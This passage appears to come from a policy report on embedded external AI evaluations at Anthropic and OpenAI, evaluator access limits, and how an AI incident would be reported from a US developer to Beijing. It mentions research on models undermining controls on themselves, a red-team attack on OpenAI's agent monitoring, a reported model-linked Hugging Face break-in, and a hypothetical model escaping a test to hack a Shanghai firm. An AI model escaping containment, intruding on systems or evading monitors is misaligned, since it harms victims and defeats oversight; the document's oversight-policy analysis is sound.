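Readers of the assessment also have to take much of it on trust. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much is missing.

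OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

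Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The article also reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but concluded that they did not meet Altman's promise.

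Even limited access can reveal more than a test of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *Updates* list an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol from June 26, less than a month before OpenAI disclosed the model's part in the break-in. They also describe a three-week exercise in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

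### Whether a foreign government could rely on the evaluators

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but that the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

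Evaluators' shortages of money and staff are easier to fix than their lack of authority. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But an AI company can let a voluntary arrangement end if evaluators find something embarrassing, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for that reason. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

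A British parliamentary committee has already tested how much a foreign public body can learn from an American AI company. On November 27 the House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted report. In a letter of December 4, the company refused to provide the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not to keep it from the committee (Byrne, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

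Byrne has the better argument if his committee can keep the material safe. Anthropic has some reason to worry, since every additional reader is another target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. It limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

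If Anthropic will not show the evidence to lawmakers in an allied country, it is unlikely to show it to the Chinese government. A foreign government could still learn something from the published conclusions, especially those unfavorable to the company, but it could not treat them as proof that the company was keeping an agreement. For proof, it would need evaluators whom both governments accepted, a legal right of access and a duty to report any obstruction.

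Such evaluators could protect trade secrets by answering only narrow questions, such as whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. Governments already draw on some of these experts, including METR, which assists the EU's AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. But China would probably insist on choosing some of the evaluators, and American officials would have to decide whether to let them in.

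### From a company's alarm to a foreign government

Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer's model escapes from a test and breaks into a software company in Shanghai. The developer does not notice. The Shanghai company finds the intrusion the next day but cannot tell who is responsible.

Three days after the break-in, the developer links it to its own test. The developer then has 72 hours to report the incident in New York, and normally 15 days in California. The table assumes that the incident meets the legal definition, that the developer uses all the time allowed, that the state takes a day to tell the federal government, and that federal officials take two more days to approve a notice to the Chinese government.

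| Step | Under a 72-hour deadline | Under a 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer connects the break-in with its test | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Developer reports to the state | Day 6 | Day 18 |
| State informs Washington | Day 7 | Day 19 |
| Washington notifies Beijing | Day 9 | Day 21 |

Only the two reporting deadlines come from law, and the real delay could be longer. Neither state law requires the US government to tell China anything, and California might not require a report if nobody was hurt. There has been uncertainty in Britain too. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), written after the Hugging Face break-in, a parliamentary committee asked ministers what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

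Some detail is also lost at each step. The developer has logs of what the model did, the instructions it received and perhaps a record of its reasoning. California requires little more than the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Federal officials might then remove the model's name, the weakness it exploited and any information that export rules cover. Beijing could receive just a message that an American company's model had caused the break-in by accident.

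A short warning could still prevent a crisis if it arrived on the second day. By the ninth day, Chinese officials might already have blamed the US government, and they would want to see the logs before changing their minds. The first warning should therefore be fast and simple, and the evidence could follow later. It could state when the incident happened, whether the model was still active, whether anyone had ordered the attack and whom to call. If the two governments agreed on this form in advance, lawyers would not have to review every sentence during an emergency.

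Developers could send that first warning to a federal office within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, while preparing the state report. If the US government took another day to pass it on, the Chinese government would receive it on day five. The largest remaining delay would be the three days before the developer realized that its model was responsible, which no reporting deadline can shorten.

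The victim could shorten it, because the Shanghai company would be the first to know about the attack, as Hugging Face was in July. Beijing could use the channel to ask whether an American model might be involved, and Washington could ask all five leading developers that day. The developers could search their logs for the Shanghai company's internet addresses within hours.

The developer would have no logs to search if the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model and run it without using the developer's servers. If the attacker had rented computers, a cloud company might have useful records. Otherwise investigators would have to rely on evidence left by the attack. An incident channel that included only the leading developers would miss these cases, so the channel should also accept reports from cloud companies, security firms and victims.
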